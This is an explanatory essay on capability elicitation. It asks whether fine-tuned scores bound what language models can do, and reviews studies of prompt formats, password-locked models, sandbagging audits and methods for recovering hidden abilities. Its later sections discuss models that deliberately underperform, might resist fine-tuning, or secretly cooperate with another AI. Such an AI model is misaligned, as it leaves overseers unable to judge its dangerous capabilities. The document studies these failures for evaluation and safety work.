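A low S(i, j) may reflect damage from fine-tuning, as in the invented table and the real mT5 trivia scores. It does not show that the original model lacked the ability, so an evaluator should give the original model the same test.

The original model's score can be misleading too. mT5 originally scored 0% on OpenbookQA because it did not answer with a letter. Training a soft prompt with the model's parameters frozen raised the score to 73.6%. The soft prompt may have learned something about the task, but the model must already have had most of the knowledge needed for that score.

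So neither S(i, j) nor S(0, j) can show that the original model is incapable of the task on format j. Fine-tuning a fresh copy on format j is a better test. The damage from fine-tuning exists only in the evaluator's copy, so anyone who downloads the original model starts without it.

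## When fine-tuning removes the difference between prompts

The re-tuning version of the bound requires fine-tuning a separate copy of the model on each format. Researchers who did this have often gotten nearly the same score whatever the prompt. Much of the evidence dates from 2021, when researchers wanted to know whether carefully written prompts were worth the effort. The models and most of the training sets were small by today's standards.

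### Training with an irrelevant instruction

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, fine-tuned models with 235 million to 11 billion parameters to judge whether one sentence follows from another, mainly using the RTE pairs from the mT5 experiments. They used 4 to 256 training examples, but only 16 for the largest models. They wrote more than 30 templates in advance, and in the main comparison the correct answers were always "yes" and "no".

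| Text added to the two sentences | Result after training, compared with a proper instruction |
|---|---|
| A remark about boiling bonito flakes for soup stock | No practical difference at any number of examples |
| A question about a related task, such as whether one sentence paraphrases the other | Worse for some models, the same for others |
| A question about an unrelated task, such as whether the text is sports news | Worse for some models, the same for others |
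| Nothing | Much worse for most models, though a few arrangements did nearly as well after 32 examples |

An evaluator who wrote a useless instruction would therefore have got about the same score as one who wrote a good one. The largest model in the study, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern, but Webson and Pavlick gave it 16 examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it.

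The answer words mattered far more than the instruction. With 32 examples and the best instruction, ALBERT, the smallest model, had a median accuracy 22 points higher when "yes" meant yes than when "yes" and "no" were swapped. Models learned more slowly even with natural alternatives such as "agree" and "disagree", which did not catch up with "yes" and "no" until 256 examples. With arbitrary pairs such as "cat" and "dog", models often struggled to reach a median accuracy of 60% after 64 examples, when guessing would give about 50%. Models often did better with a misleading instruction and "yes" and "no" than with a good instruction and "cat" and "dog".

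Fine-tuning in *SALSA* nearly closed a similar gap for swapped answers, so these differences may depend on the fine-tuning data. But with only 50 examples, an unfamiliar pair of labels could still lower an evaluator's score considerably.

### Training with no instruction at all

In *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2021) removed the instruction from the prompt and kept only the input and a blank for the model to fill. They tested RoBERTa (330 million parameters) and ALBERT on eight classification tasks. They used 16 examples per label for training and 16 to decide when to stop training, and repeated the experiments with ten different samples.

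They also tried two ways of fine-tuning, adjusting either all the parameters or only the bias terms. Bias terms are constants that the network adds during its calculations, and they make up about 0.1% of the parameters. The table averages the published scores over the eight tasks, some of which use accuracy and others F1.

| Model and parameters trained | With a written prompt | With no prompt text |
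|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, all parameters | 72.1 | 69.9 |
| RoBERTa, bias terms only | 72.6 | 72.5 |
| ALBERT, all parameters | 74.2 | 70.0 |
| ALBERT, bias terms only | 74.2 | 65.4 |

RoBERTa's average scores are close across prompts, but its scores on individual tasks can differ a lot. When all of RoBERTa's parameters were trained, dropping the prompt lowered its RTE score from 68.8 to 54.6 and raised its QNLI score from 57.4 to 65.8. Training only the bias terms narrowed the RTE gap to half a point (64.9 and 65.4). For ALBERT, the same change in method widened the average gap between prompts. So a gap between formats can depend on the training method, and an evaluator who finds one should try another method before attributing the gap to the format.

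In one of these results, the fine-tuned score on one format did not limit what prompting alone could do on another. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, ALBERT scored 53.7 after all its parameters were fine-tuned without prompt text. Without fine-tuning, but with solved examples in the prompt, it scored 68.0. An evaluator who reported 53.7 as the maximum would have underestimated what a user could get by prompting alone by about 14 points. Fine-tuning with the written prompt gave 73.5, so the bound would have held.

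Logan and colleagues chose the order of the input and the blank arbitrarily, and another order might have worked better. Order made a large difference on one task, and scores on the small held-out set predicted the best order well. An evaluator could therefore use such a set to compare several layouts before a final test. On average, fine-tuning without prompt text still did far better than putting examples in the prompt, which scored 54.0 with RoBERTa and 37.1 with ALBERT.

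### The value of a prompt in training examples

To measure how much data it would take to replace a prompt, Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, trained RoBERTa in two ways. In one, the model filled a blank in a written prompt with words such as "yes" or "no". In the other, it saw only the input, and a new output layer produced a class number. This layer starts with random parameters, so training has to teach it what each class means.

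They trained both versions on amounts of data from 10 examples up to the full dataset, with four runs at each amount, for a total of 1,892 runs. For each level of accuracy that both versions reached, they measured how many more examples the version without a prompt had needed, and then averaged over those levels. On this measure, the prompt was worth:

- about 3,500 examples on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs;
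- about 750 on BoolQ;
- about 280 on RTE;
- about 90 on CB, which has only 250 examples in total.

On WiC, a test of word meanings, the prompt was worth about −420 examples, so the model learned faster without it.

Le Scao and Rush replaced the answer words with random first names to find out how much of the benefit came from the words' meaning. On CB, the benefit had been worth 90 training examples, and the replacement removed 78 of them. On MNLI, the benefit fell by about 150 examples, with an uncertainty of 250, so it may not have fallen at all. With plenty of data, the model apparently learned what the names stood for.

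The most direct evidence on the re-tuning version comes from comparing different written prompts for the same task. Their confidence intervals largely overlapped in nearly every case, and a run's random starting point usually mattered more than the prompt. The exception was one BoolQ prompt, which had a clear advantage when there was little data. Four runs could easily miss a difference of a few points, but they would probably have shown one as large as the differences seen between prompts without fine-tuning.

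Le Scao and Rush found that the number of examples a prompt is worth did not fall on large datasets, although the prompt improved the score by less.

### Why the difference fades

A simple learning curve explains this. Suppose that a model trained on n examples without a prompt scores

S(n) = 90 − 300/√n

percent. (This curve is invented.) It rises steeply at first and then flattens towards 90%. A prompt worth k examples moves the model along the same curve, so its score is S(n + k). The advantage is S(n + k) − S(n), which is roughly k times the slope of the curve. The value of k never changes, but the slope becomes so small that the advantage nearly disappears.

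Other formats may have different effects from a head start. One might make each example less useful, so that the model needs four times as many to reach the same score. Another might hide information the model needs, for example by cutting off the end of a long passage, which would lower the score at which the curve flattens.

| Invented scores (%) | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
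|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 60.0 | 80.5 | 87.0 |
| Prompt worth 300 examples | 75.0 | 81.7 | 87.0 |
| Format that needs four times the data | 30.0 | 71.0 | 84.0 |
| Format that hides something (limit of 80%) | 50.0 | 70.5 | 77.0 |

A head start of 300 examples adds 15 points to the score at first and almost nothing by the end. The format that needs four times the data also catches up, but much more slowly. At 1,000 examples it scores about the same as the format with a lower limit, so someone who trained only on that amount could not tell the two apart. Training on several amounts of data and plotting the scores would help distinguish these cases.

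The differently worded chess prompts, which converged after training, fit the head-start pattern. Chapman's results don't show which pattern the two chess layouts follow.

Le Scao and Rush show that the gap between the curves with and without a prompt shrank on their datasets, but not that it would reach zero on others. Their calculation assumes that the two curves would converge given enough data, which is almost the same as the re-tuning version of the claim, so their work doesn't settle whether all formats eventually reach the same score.

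### Templates in reinforcement learning

One might expect a bad template to do more lasting harm in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning depends on the model's own successes.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested this on mathematics with base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions or hold conversations. They used three templates, one of which gave only the question. The Qwen-Math template put the question in a chat format and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The R1 template described a conversation between a user and an assistant who thinks inside one pair of tags and answers inside another. They also tried prompting with four solved examples. The table gives the average score on five maths tests before any reinforcement learning.

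| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 33.1% | 38.2% |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Four solved examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% |

Liu and colleagues suspect that the Qwen models did best with the question alone because their original training included questions followed directly by answers. If so, adding a template made the prompt less like the training data.

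They then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model separately with each of the three templates. Given a suitable set of training questions, it reached about 40% with every template. The gap between the best and worst templates, originally 25 points, had nearly disappeared. The 40% is an approximate reading of the training curves, so a gap of a few points may remain.

This is good evidence for the re-tuning version, and it also changes how to read the gain from training. The score under the R1 template rose by about 32 points, but removing the template would have given the untrained model 25 of those points. Training added about 7 points over the best untrained prompt. The prompt-only version also held here, since no prompt brought the original model near 40%.

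The choice of training questions mattered most under the R1 template, which was the worst one. A narrow set of questions led to a lower final score there, so the re-tuning version would have failed for an evaluator who combined that template with a poor question set. Under the Qwen-Math template, training on about 8,000 grade-school problems gave the best final score and nearly doubled the model's accuracy on much harder tests. These problems probably taught the model to use what it already knew, since such easy problems can hardly have taught it competition mathematics. That explanation fits the intuition that Chapman set out to attack.

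A bad template can still prevent learning altogether. In the method Liu and colleagues used, the model writes a group of answers to each question. An answer gets a reward R of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and training then strengthens or weakens it according to

A = R − (average reward in the group).

If one answer in a group of eight is right, it gets 7/8 and the others get −1/8. If all eight are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would have a correct answer in fewer than 1% of such groups. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.0% with the R1 template, but the comparison of templates during training covered only the smaller model, whose score of 7.9% gave it something to build on. (The 0.0% comes from taking the most likely token at every step, and random sampling might have found some correct answers.)

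The original training also seems to limit the final score. Llama-3.2-3B, a general model with little mathematical training, gained very little from the same kind of reinforcement learning. It gained much more after further training on mathematical text, and no template would have replaced that training.

### Examples in the prompt or in the training data

For the prompt-only version, the strongest alternative to fine-tuning is often in-context learning, which puts solved examples in the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Does it ever beat fine-tuning on the same examples?

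In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) argued that earlier comparisons were unfair because they set large prompted models against much smaller fine-tuned ones. They compared in-context learning and fine-tuning on the same seven OPT models, which ranged from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They gave both methods the same 16 examples and repeated this for ten different samples of 16. Fine-tuning went through the examples 40 times.

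Fine-tuning and putting examples in the prompt worked about equally well on familiar kinds of test questions. On a harder test of sentence pairs that share words but differ in meaning, like the doctor and lawyer sentences in the BERT experiments, the fine-tuned models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 8 to 12 points higher than the same models with examples in the prompt. At 30 billion parameters, the fine-tuned model was 2 points behind after training on RTE and level after training on MNLI.

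Mosbach and colleagues nevertheless conclude that fine-tuning did better for the largest model. Their conclusion may differ from the figures above because of how they chose which stage of a training run to count. Those figures use the stage that did best on familiar questions, while some of their other results use the stage that did best on the harder test. An evaluator who wants the highest score has good reason to choose the stage using questions from the harder test, and to keep separate questions for the final test. In one of their experiments, 50 questions were enough to identify the good stages.

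This study does not show that fine-tuning sets a cap on few-shot prompting. It compares averages, and the results of both methods varied a lot between samples, so when the averages are equal, some prompts will beat some fine-tuned models. The prompts were also basic, with one-word answers and no room to reason. OPT's context window held only 2,048 tokens, too few for even 32 of the RTE examples, while later models can fit whole training sets in theirs.

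Two years later, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, did put whole training sets, or large parts of them, into the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They also fine-tuned the model on the same material and compared the two methods on questions that required using the information in a new way.

One set described invented celebrities. For example, the model learned that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film, always with her name first. The test gave the description and asked which of four names matched it. With all the descriptions in its prompt, the model got almost every question right. After ordinary fine-tuning, it got almost none right, although guessing would give 25%. It chose names that had come at the end of a sentence in training, whatever the question, much as mT5 kept answering "True"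 or "False".

In-context learning also did better on simple logical deductions and, by a smaller margin, on made-up facts such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The researchers then built a larger set of about 2,200 short articles that used nonsense words for real animals, objects and their properties. In-context learning did better overall on these too, even though the prompt held only an eighth of the articles. It did somewhat better even on questions that reworded facts from the training set, which were the closest to what the fine-tuned model had learned.

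*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, warned that fine-tuning on narrow data risks teaching a model something too narrow. The Gemini results suggest that this matters more when a model has to learn new facts and draw conclusions from them than when it mostly has to learn which answer to give for a familiar kind of judgement, as in the OPT experiments. Someone who fine-tunes a model on technical documents and then asks questions about them is closer to Gemini's case, and might well do better by pasting the documents into the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model and relied heavily on nonsense words, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to real documents.

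They also closed the gap by giving the model the training documents in a prompt, asking it to write out what followed from them, and adding the results to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then did about as well as in-context learning on the celebrities, and in many cases better on the larger set. When a prompt beats a fine-tuned model, an evaluator can likewise collect the good answers that the prompt produces, train on them, and test again. This takes more work than a single training run, but it makes the prompt-only version much less likely to fail on any prompt the evaluator has thought of, though it doesn't help with prompts the evaluator has missed.

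## Password-locked models: a test where the hidden ability is known

None of the experiments so far shows how close fine-tuning came to the best the model could do. A higher score on one format shows that a lower score on another was not the model's limit. But equal scores across formats don't show that the model has reached its limit, because they may all fall short by the same amount.

Researchers can get around this by hiding an ability they know the model has and then trying to recover it. A Redwood Research post, *Password-locked models*, introduced the idea, and Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and two co-authors ran the main experiments in 2024, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A password-locked model gives good answers only when the prompt contains a specific string, the password. The researchers fine-tune the model without the password, then compare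 its score with the one it got with the password before fine-tuning. Krasheninnikov (2024), in a short talk about the study, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, explains that because the ability is definitely there, the researchers can tell whether they have recovered it.

The password works like an extreme change of format. The problem stays the same, and one added sentence decides whether the model solves it. If i is the plain prompt and j is the same prompt with the password, the experiment tests the prompt-only version of the bound, S(0, j) ≤ S(i, i) + ε. An ordinary evaluator doesn't know which j to worry about, but here the researchers do. They can also measure how much of the hidden ability fine-tuning restores:

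recovery = (S(i, i) − S(0, i)) / (S(0, j) − S(0, i)).

A fine-tuned score below the password score can't be an upper bound on what the model can do, because the model already does better with the password. A fine-tuned score that reaches the password score isn't necessarily an upper bound either, since a better prompt or more training might raise the score further.

### Building the test

The password must not help with the task. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt gets the model to show it, and a prompt that supplies the ability doesn't count. For translating single French words, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary. Their usual password, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", gives no information about how to solve the task.

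In one test they used MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, with a mathematical version of DeepSeek 7B as the strong model and the much weaker Pythia-1B as the weak one. They split the problems into four parts:

1. With 10% of the problems, they fine-tuned Pythia-1B on DeepSeek's solutions, so that it would at least attempt an answer. It still got nearly all of them wrong.
2. With 40%, they trained DeepSeek to give its own kind of solution when the password was present and Pythia's kind when it was absent.
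3. They drew on another 30% to fine-tune the locked model on solutions by GPT-4, without the password.
4. They tested the result on the last 20%, again without the password.

Before step 3, the locked model solved about 3% of the problems without the password and roughly 45% with it. If fine-tuning had raised the score without the password to 41%, for example, the recovery would have been (41 − 3)/(45 − 3), or about 90%.

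The researchers ran similar tests on writing code, explaining the mistake in a program, and answering questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects.

Prompting alone did not unlock the model. On MATH, Greenblatt and colleagues put up to ten solved examples in the prompt, tried two common ways to get around a model's restrictions, and paraphrased the password. Only strings very close to the real password raised the score. Someone who could only prompt this model would have concluded that it was very bad at competition mathematics.

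### Number and quality of demonstrations

On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, as long as the model was trained on it many times. Going from 4 demonstrations to 512 added little. On MATH, eight examples were enough for most of the recovery, which Krasheninnikov calls "insanely high sample efficiency". Eight solutions are very unlikely to have taught the model the mathematics, which fits the intuition that Chapman attacks.

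MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Each MMLU answer is one of four letters, so it conveys at most two bits, while a worked solution gives the model many tokens to learn from.

Low-quality demonstrations limited the locked model's score, and adding more of them did not remove the limit. When trained on solutions by Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama-7B, probably because it couldn't copy all of Llama-7B's errors. But it often scored far below what it achieved with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this shortfall weakens the conclusions of evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

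Good demonstrations can also fail if the model can't imitate them well. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on reference explanations of bugs in programs, a large gap remained. The gap almost disappeared when they instead used explanations by the strong model whose behaviour the password unlocks. An evaluator rarely has such examples, because they come from the hidden behaviour.

In one control, fine-tuning the locked model on a few of the weak model's own answers slightly raised its score on two of the four tasks, though it should not have helped. Some of the recovery may therefore come from training disturbing the lock, regardless of what the examples contain. The effect was too small to explain more than a fraction of the main results.

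### Rewards instead of demonstrations

For some dangerous tasks, nobody can write a good demonstration, but a program or an expert can recognize a good answer. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also tried several kinds of reinforcement learning. In one, called expert iteration, the model answered 640 problems, a scorer picked the best 64 answers, and the researchers trained the model on those. They repeated this for 50 rounds.

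Expert iteration recovered most of the ability to write code and explain mistakes when the locked model's behaviour was initially good enough. It did much worse on MATH when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, and it recovered nothing when the locked model produced random tokens.

The model's starting accuracy strongly affects the quality of the first round's training examples. A model that solves 3% of 640 problems gets about 19 right, so the scorer has to fill the other 45 of the 64 places with wrong answers, and about 70% of the examples are bad. A model that solves 10% gets 64 right, which is enough to fill every place with a correct answer.

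As with the R1 template, an evaluator learns little about a model's ability when reinforcement learning fails from a very low starting score. First fine-tuning the model on 16 mediocre answers from a somewhat better model often helped reinforcement learning reach a high score in fewer steps.

### Training on one subject and testing on another

Evaluators usually have demonstrations for only part of what they want to test. To imitate this, the researchers fine-tuned locked models on one kind of problem and tested them on others.

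- In MATH, demonstrations from algebra, geometry or number problems alone restored the other categories as well as a mixture of all of them did. The same was true of demonstrations from a single level of difficulty.
- In MMLU, transfer was usually good but depended on which subject the researchers trained on.
- In a model with both its coding and its mathematics locked, training on one also restored much of the other.

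Transfer was strong even with only 4 demonstrations for MATH and 16 for MMLU. The researchers suggest that giving correct answers in general is more natural for the model than giving them only in, say, biology.

To test whether this worked only because a single password had locked everything, the researchers trained other models with a separate password for each kind of problem. Training on one kind still restored the rest about as well as before. However, these locks were less complete. With no password, the model that had a password for each level of difficulty solved about 31% of the problems, compared with about 4% for the ordinary locked model, so there was much less ability left to recover.

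In another variation, the researchers left one category out when they created the lock. The lock spread to that category anyway, and demonstrations from it worked no better than those from a category they had locked directly. An evaluator therefore can't assume that demonstrations from a subject nobody meant to suppress will recover the hidden ability more easily.

### A lock made from a format

In the smaller experiment that comes closest to the question of prompt formats, Greenblatt and colleagues used the language and layout of the problem instead of a password. The model learned to solve problems well when they were in English with mathematics in LaTeX, a standard typesetting code, and badly when they were in Spanish with mathematics in plain keyboard characters. The researchers then fine-tuned it on a few good solutions in the Spanish format.

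After a few demonstrations, the model produced correct solutions in Spanish, although its lock training had included no good answers in that format. This also worked when Spanish was the good format and English the bad one. According to *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, these models were as easy to unlock as those with an ordinary password, and reinforcement learning also worked about as well.

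So fine-tuning can overcome a very bad format with little effort, at least when someone has trained the model to do badly in it. In Chapman's chess experiment, where nobody had locked the model, fine-tuning did not raise performance in the worse layout to the level of the better one.

### When training beats the password

At the end of 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) described a larger test by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the safety organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Another team had to work out which two. Both locked models came from Llama-3.3-70B, which is ten times the size of the DeepSeek model.

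Prompting was unreliable because it raised the scores of ordinary models about as much as those of the locked ones, even when the added text had nothing to do with the task. But fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration from a stronger model restored both locked models' performance on the task the demonstration came from.

It often did more than that. The first locked model, Cedar, always ended up above the score it had with its password. The second, Oak, underperformed on only one test, a set of hacking challenges. The password raised Oak's score there by 13 percentage points, and training raised it by about 35. Had the researchers treated the password score as the limit, they would have been wrong by more than 20 points. (They kept the stage of training with the highest score, so luck may have contributed a little.)

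Some of these gains came from learning the answer in training rather than from hidden ability. At tic-tac-toe, nearly every model reached almost 100% after training, including those with no hidden ability. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

Models without a password lock also gained 10 points on two tests where copying could not explain the gain, one of difficult science questions and one of general reasoning. Their scores with the original prompts were apparently below what they could do, too.

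Transfer between tasks was less dependable than in 2024. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and for most of them, a demonstration on one improved its scores on the others. A single answer to a science question raised its score on the hacking challenges by 17% and its tic-tac-toe score to 100%. But for Oak, a demonstration of general reasoning improved its general reasoning score by 7% and did not improve its hacking score. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests did not help. Refusals fell almost to zero, but most test scores fell too. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training on the task being evaluated.

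### Recovering the ability without training

*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 benchmark by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared several methods of recovering models' hidden abilities. Prompting and fine-tuning could both recover them, although only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Steering, which makes a fixed change to the model's internal state while it processes a prompt, failed. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) summarize these results and dispute one of them in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*.

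Le and colleagues obtained much better results by setting part of the internal state to a chosen value instead of pushing it. The internal state at each step is a long vector h. They compare its average when the model answers well with its average when it answers badly, and call the direction of the difference v (scaled to length 1). They then replace h with

h − (h · v)v + tv,

where t is the usual position along v when the model answers well. The rest of h stays the same.

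In one locked model with 1.5 billion parameters, the position along v was −28 without the password and +68 with it. As the researchers increased this value, accuracy stayed low, then rose steeply around +31, which is 61% of the way from −28 to +68. Setting it to 0 recovered only 26% of the lost performance. This explains why a push of the wrong size does almost nothing.

On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the method recovered 94–101% of the gap, about the same as fine-tuning. It also recovered 94% and 99% on two of the benchmark's own models, but only 44% on a third. It needs just two to five pairs of good and bad behaviour to find the direction. Someone without the password would have to get the good behaviour another way, such as from a few honest examples.

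### A case where prompting won

The most direct evidence that fine-tuning does not bound what a locked model can do comes from *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). It compares several methods on four versions of Mistral. Two are password-locked and two are "circuit-broken", meaning that training has diverted their internal processing from its usual course on certain material. Each pair consists of a base model and an instruction-trained one.

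| Accuracy (%) | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| The paper's own change to the model's weights | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

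On the two password-locked models, prompting with five examples beat LoRA fine-tuning by 19 and 30 points, so the prompt-only version of the bound fails badly. The paper's method shows that a change to the weights could recover most of the ability. The poor fine-tuning results therefore show that these runs were weak, not that changing the weights can't do better.

The runs were also unstable. Each LoRA score is an average of five trials, with a variation of about 12 points for the base model and 11 for the other. A careful evaluator would keep the best run, but even that would probably have scored lower than prompting. If these figures are standard deviations and the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of five would average about 53% for the base model and 34% for the other.

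Solved examples evidently unlocked these models much more easily than those of Greenblatt and colleagues, where ten examples had no effect and a little fine-tuning restored nearly all of the hidden ability. On the circuit-broken base model, solved examples left the score at 27%, while starting the answer for the model or fine-tuning it raised the score to between 55% and 61%. An evaluator can't know in advance which kind of model they have, and the effort of trying both prompting and training is small compared with the harm of a 30-point error.

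### How far a lock resembles a natural failure

All of these locks were deliberate. A model may do badly on an unfamiliar layout for quite different reasons, and if so, how quickly fine-tuning removes a lock is weak evidence of how quickly it would improve the model's performance on that layout.

A password-locked model already has the full ability ready to use. Its training included many good answers with the password, so good answers remain what *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* calls "salient". Even without the password, the model is probably closer to giving them than it would be in a natural case. The model also needs only a simple rule to decide which kind of answer to give. The steep rise in accuracy that Le and colleagues found is consistent with this, since one position in the internal state acts almost like a switch. Nobody has found such a switch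 for the two chess layouts. If GPT-3.5 had trouble working out the board from separate messages, fine-tuning would have had to improve that skill, which is harder than turning on one that already works.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this concern on very small models with 18 million parameters, which learned to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. Some models learned the functions first and were locked afterwards. Others were trained with the lock from the start, which is more like a weakness left by a model's original training. Unlocking the second group took two to four times as many demonstrations, though the number was still small.

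Whether a correction works also seems to depend on what caused the failure. Le and colleagues compared models told to underperform in a prompt with models fine-tuned to underperform. The directions that separated good from bad answers were almost unrelated in the two cases, and a correction for one did not work on the other. But in the fine-tuned models, a direction found with school science questions also restored answers on hazardous biology and computer security. So success against one password is good evidence about other passwords, and much weaker evidence about an awkward prompt layout.

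In a post about the study, Roger and Greenblatt accept much of this. They consider the experiments a useful check on elicitation from models that fail by accident, but call password-locked models "not an amazing model" of such failures. According to the paper, far more demonstrations may be necessary when good answers are less salient.

In one respect, the locks are harder to overcome than natural failures caused by an unlucky prompt layout, because the researchers trained the model to do badly under the evaluator's prompt. That makes the recovery from one or a few demonstrations impressive. But it is mainly evidence about abilities that are intact and switched off. It doesn't show how many demonstrations an evaluator would need when a format leaves an ability only partly working.

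## What must be true for a fine-tuned score to be an upper bound

An evaluator who wants to treat a fine-tuned score as an upper bound first has to decide what the bound should cover. Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation:

- Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that a person could get from a model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building tools around it.
- Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerous a model might become in ordinary use, because something in its inputs brings out behaviour that the tests did not.

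Suppose we worry that a model could insert hidden security flaws into a company's software. An upper bound on what people can get the model to do has to cover a skilled programmer who asks for such flaws in the most effective way. The model might also insert them unasked after reading something in the company's files, and an upper bound on what it does in deployment has to cover that case.

A person can search for a good prompt format and may also be able to fine-tune the model, so a bound on what people can get the model to do needs the prompt-only version and often the re-tuning version. In ordinary use nobody is searching, but the model still receives error messages, spreadsheets and other layouts that the evaluator never tried. The deployed model is usually the original one, so the relevant scores in this case are S(0, j) for each format j it receives.

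Whichever bound the evaluator wants, getting from "the model scored 60% after fine-tuning" to "it won't do much better than 60%" takes five premises:

1. The training signal rewards the best performance the model is capable of.
2. There are enough training data to reach that performance.
3. The tested format is not unusually bad for the model.
4. The test is close enough to the real task.
5. Outsiders have no better method than the evaluator.

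If each premise had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, all five would be true only 59% of the time.

### Hubinger's case for trusting fine-tuning

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that one kind of fine-tuning evaluation is very reliable. The evaluator writes questions, such as multiple-choice questions about biological weapons, and splits them at random into a training set and a test set. Training penalizes the model for every wrong answer, so a model that can answer such questions should learn to do so. Hubinger thought evaluators could probably trust the result until models are well beyond human ability, as long as a model can't interfere with its own training. He had less confidence in reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries.

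The bound could also fail if the model deliberately underperformed, although *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* argues that it would be hard for current models to resist supervised fine-tuning.

*The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* makes the similar but more general claim that, with rare exceptions, if a model that isn't wildly superhuman can do a task, and people can check whether it has done it, then existing training techniques can get the model to do it. It follows that if no existing technique works on a checkable task, the model probably can't do it. But an evaluator has usually tried only a few techniques and one format. The hypothesis could be true even if most individual training runs fell far short of what the model can do.

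Redwood Research is less worried about interference than about what it calls "more boring failures", such as having too few examples. Splitting the questions at random into training and test sets doesn't prevent these failures. It also doesn't show how the model would do on other formats, because both sets use the same template.

### Does training reward the model's best performance?

Supervised fine-tuning makes the demonstrated answer more likely, even if the model could have given a better one. A human demonstration may be a poor guide for a model with different strengths. Redwood Research notes that AI agents in RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. An agent trained to copy the experts would check less often and might do worse.

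Hubinger accepted a version of this point after a commenter gave the example of the video game Q*bert, where an AI system once found a bug that earned it an enormous number of points. Reinforcement learning might lead a model to the bug, while training on human games would require it to learn many difficult skills first. Hubinger agreed that reinforcement learning measures whether a model can find some way to do a task, while training on human games measures whether it can do the task as people do. An upper bound on harm has to cover both abilities.

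If human graders can't tell a good answer from an excellent one, their rewards won't train the model to produce the excellent one. Graders and demonstrators can partly make up for this by taking longer, since a person can spend a week on an example that an agent would produce in five minutes. The premise is most likely to hold when a program can check success directly, such as whether code breaks into a test computer.

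Even a good signal may leave rare failures in place. If a model does badly on 5 of 1,000 training tasks, fixing those five would barely change the average loss, so training may never fix them. If one of the five is the only task that could cause serious harm, the average score gives almost no information about the risk.

### Are there enough data?

Redwood Research gives a reason to expect that a few examples will often be enough: if a model does well in real use but badly in a test that differs only slightly, training has little to correct. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, a handful of demonstrations restored most of the models' hidden ability, which fits this argument. The argument is weaker when the format itself makes the task harder, as Chapman's move-by-move chess prompts may have done.

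An evaluator can check by training on different amounts of data. In the invented learning curve above, the distance from the final score is proportional to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it. If the model scores 60% after 250 examples and 66% after 1,000, the distance has halved from 12 points to 6, and the final score would be 72%. Reporting 66% as the maximum would leave out 6 points that an outsider with more data could get. Real curves may have a different shape, and a small error in either score changes the estimate a lot, so four or five amounts of data are safer than two.

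Fine-tuning might fail to bring out some abilities, however many examples the evaluator has. Redwood Research imagines a model that has long-lasting memory and learns on the job for a month. The model may have picked up this ability from practice over shorter periods, and training directly on month-long records might not work for technical reasons. Fine-tuning would then miss an ability that the model shows in use. The Gemini results are a mild present-day example, since the model drew better conclusions from documents in its prompt than from fine-tuning on them.

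### Is the test close enough to the real task?

Evaluators seldom test a dangerous act directly. They choose a measure of harm, build a safer task that resembles the act or contains its easier parts, get the best performance they can on that task, and then estimate what the result means for the original harm. Fine-tuning helps only with getting the best performance on the safer task.

The substitute may leave out something important. Redwood Research gives the example of a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains a model on five, chosen at random, and tests it on the other five. One of the ten tasks is to cooperate secretly with another AI system. If that task is in the test set and the model does badly on it, the developer can't conclude that the model lacks the ability, because the five training tasks may not have corrected whatever was holding it back.

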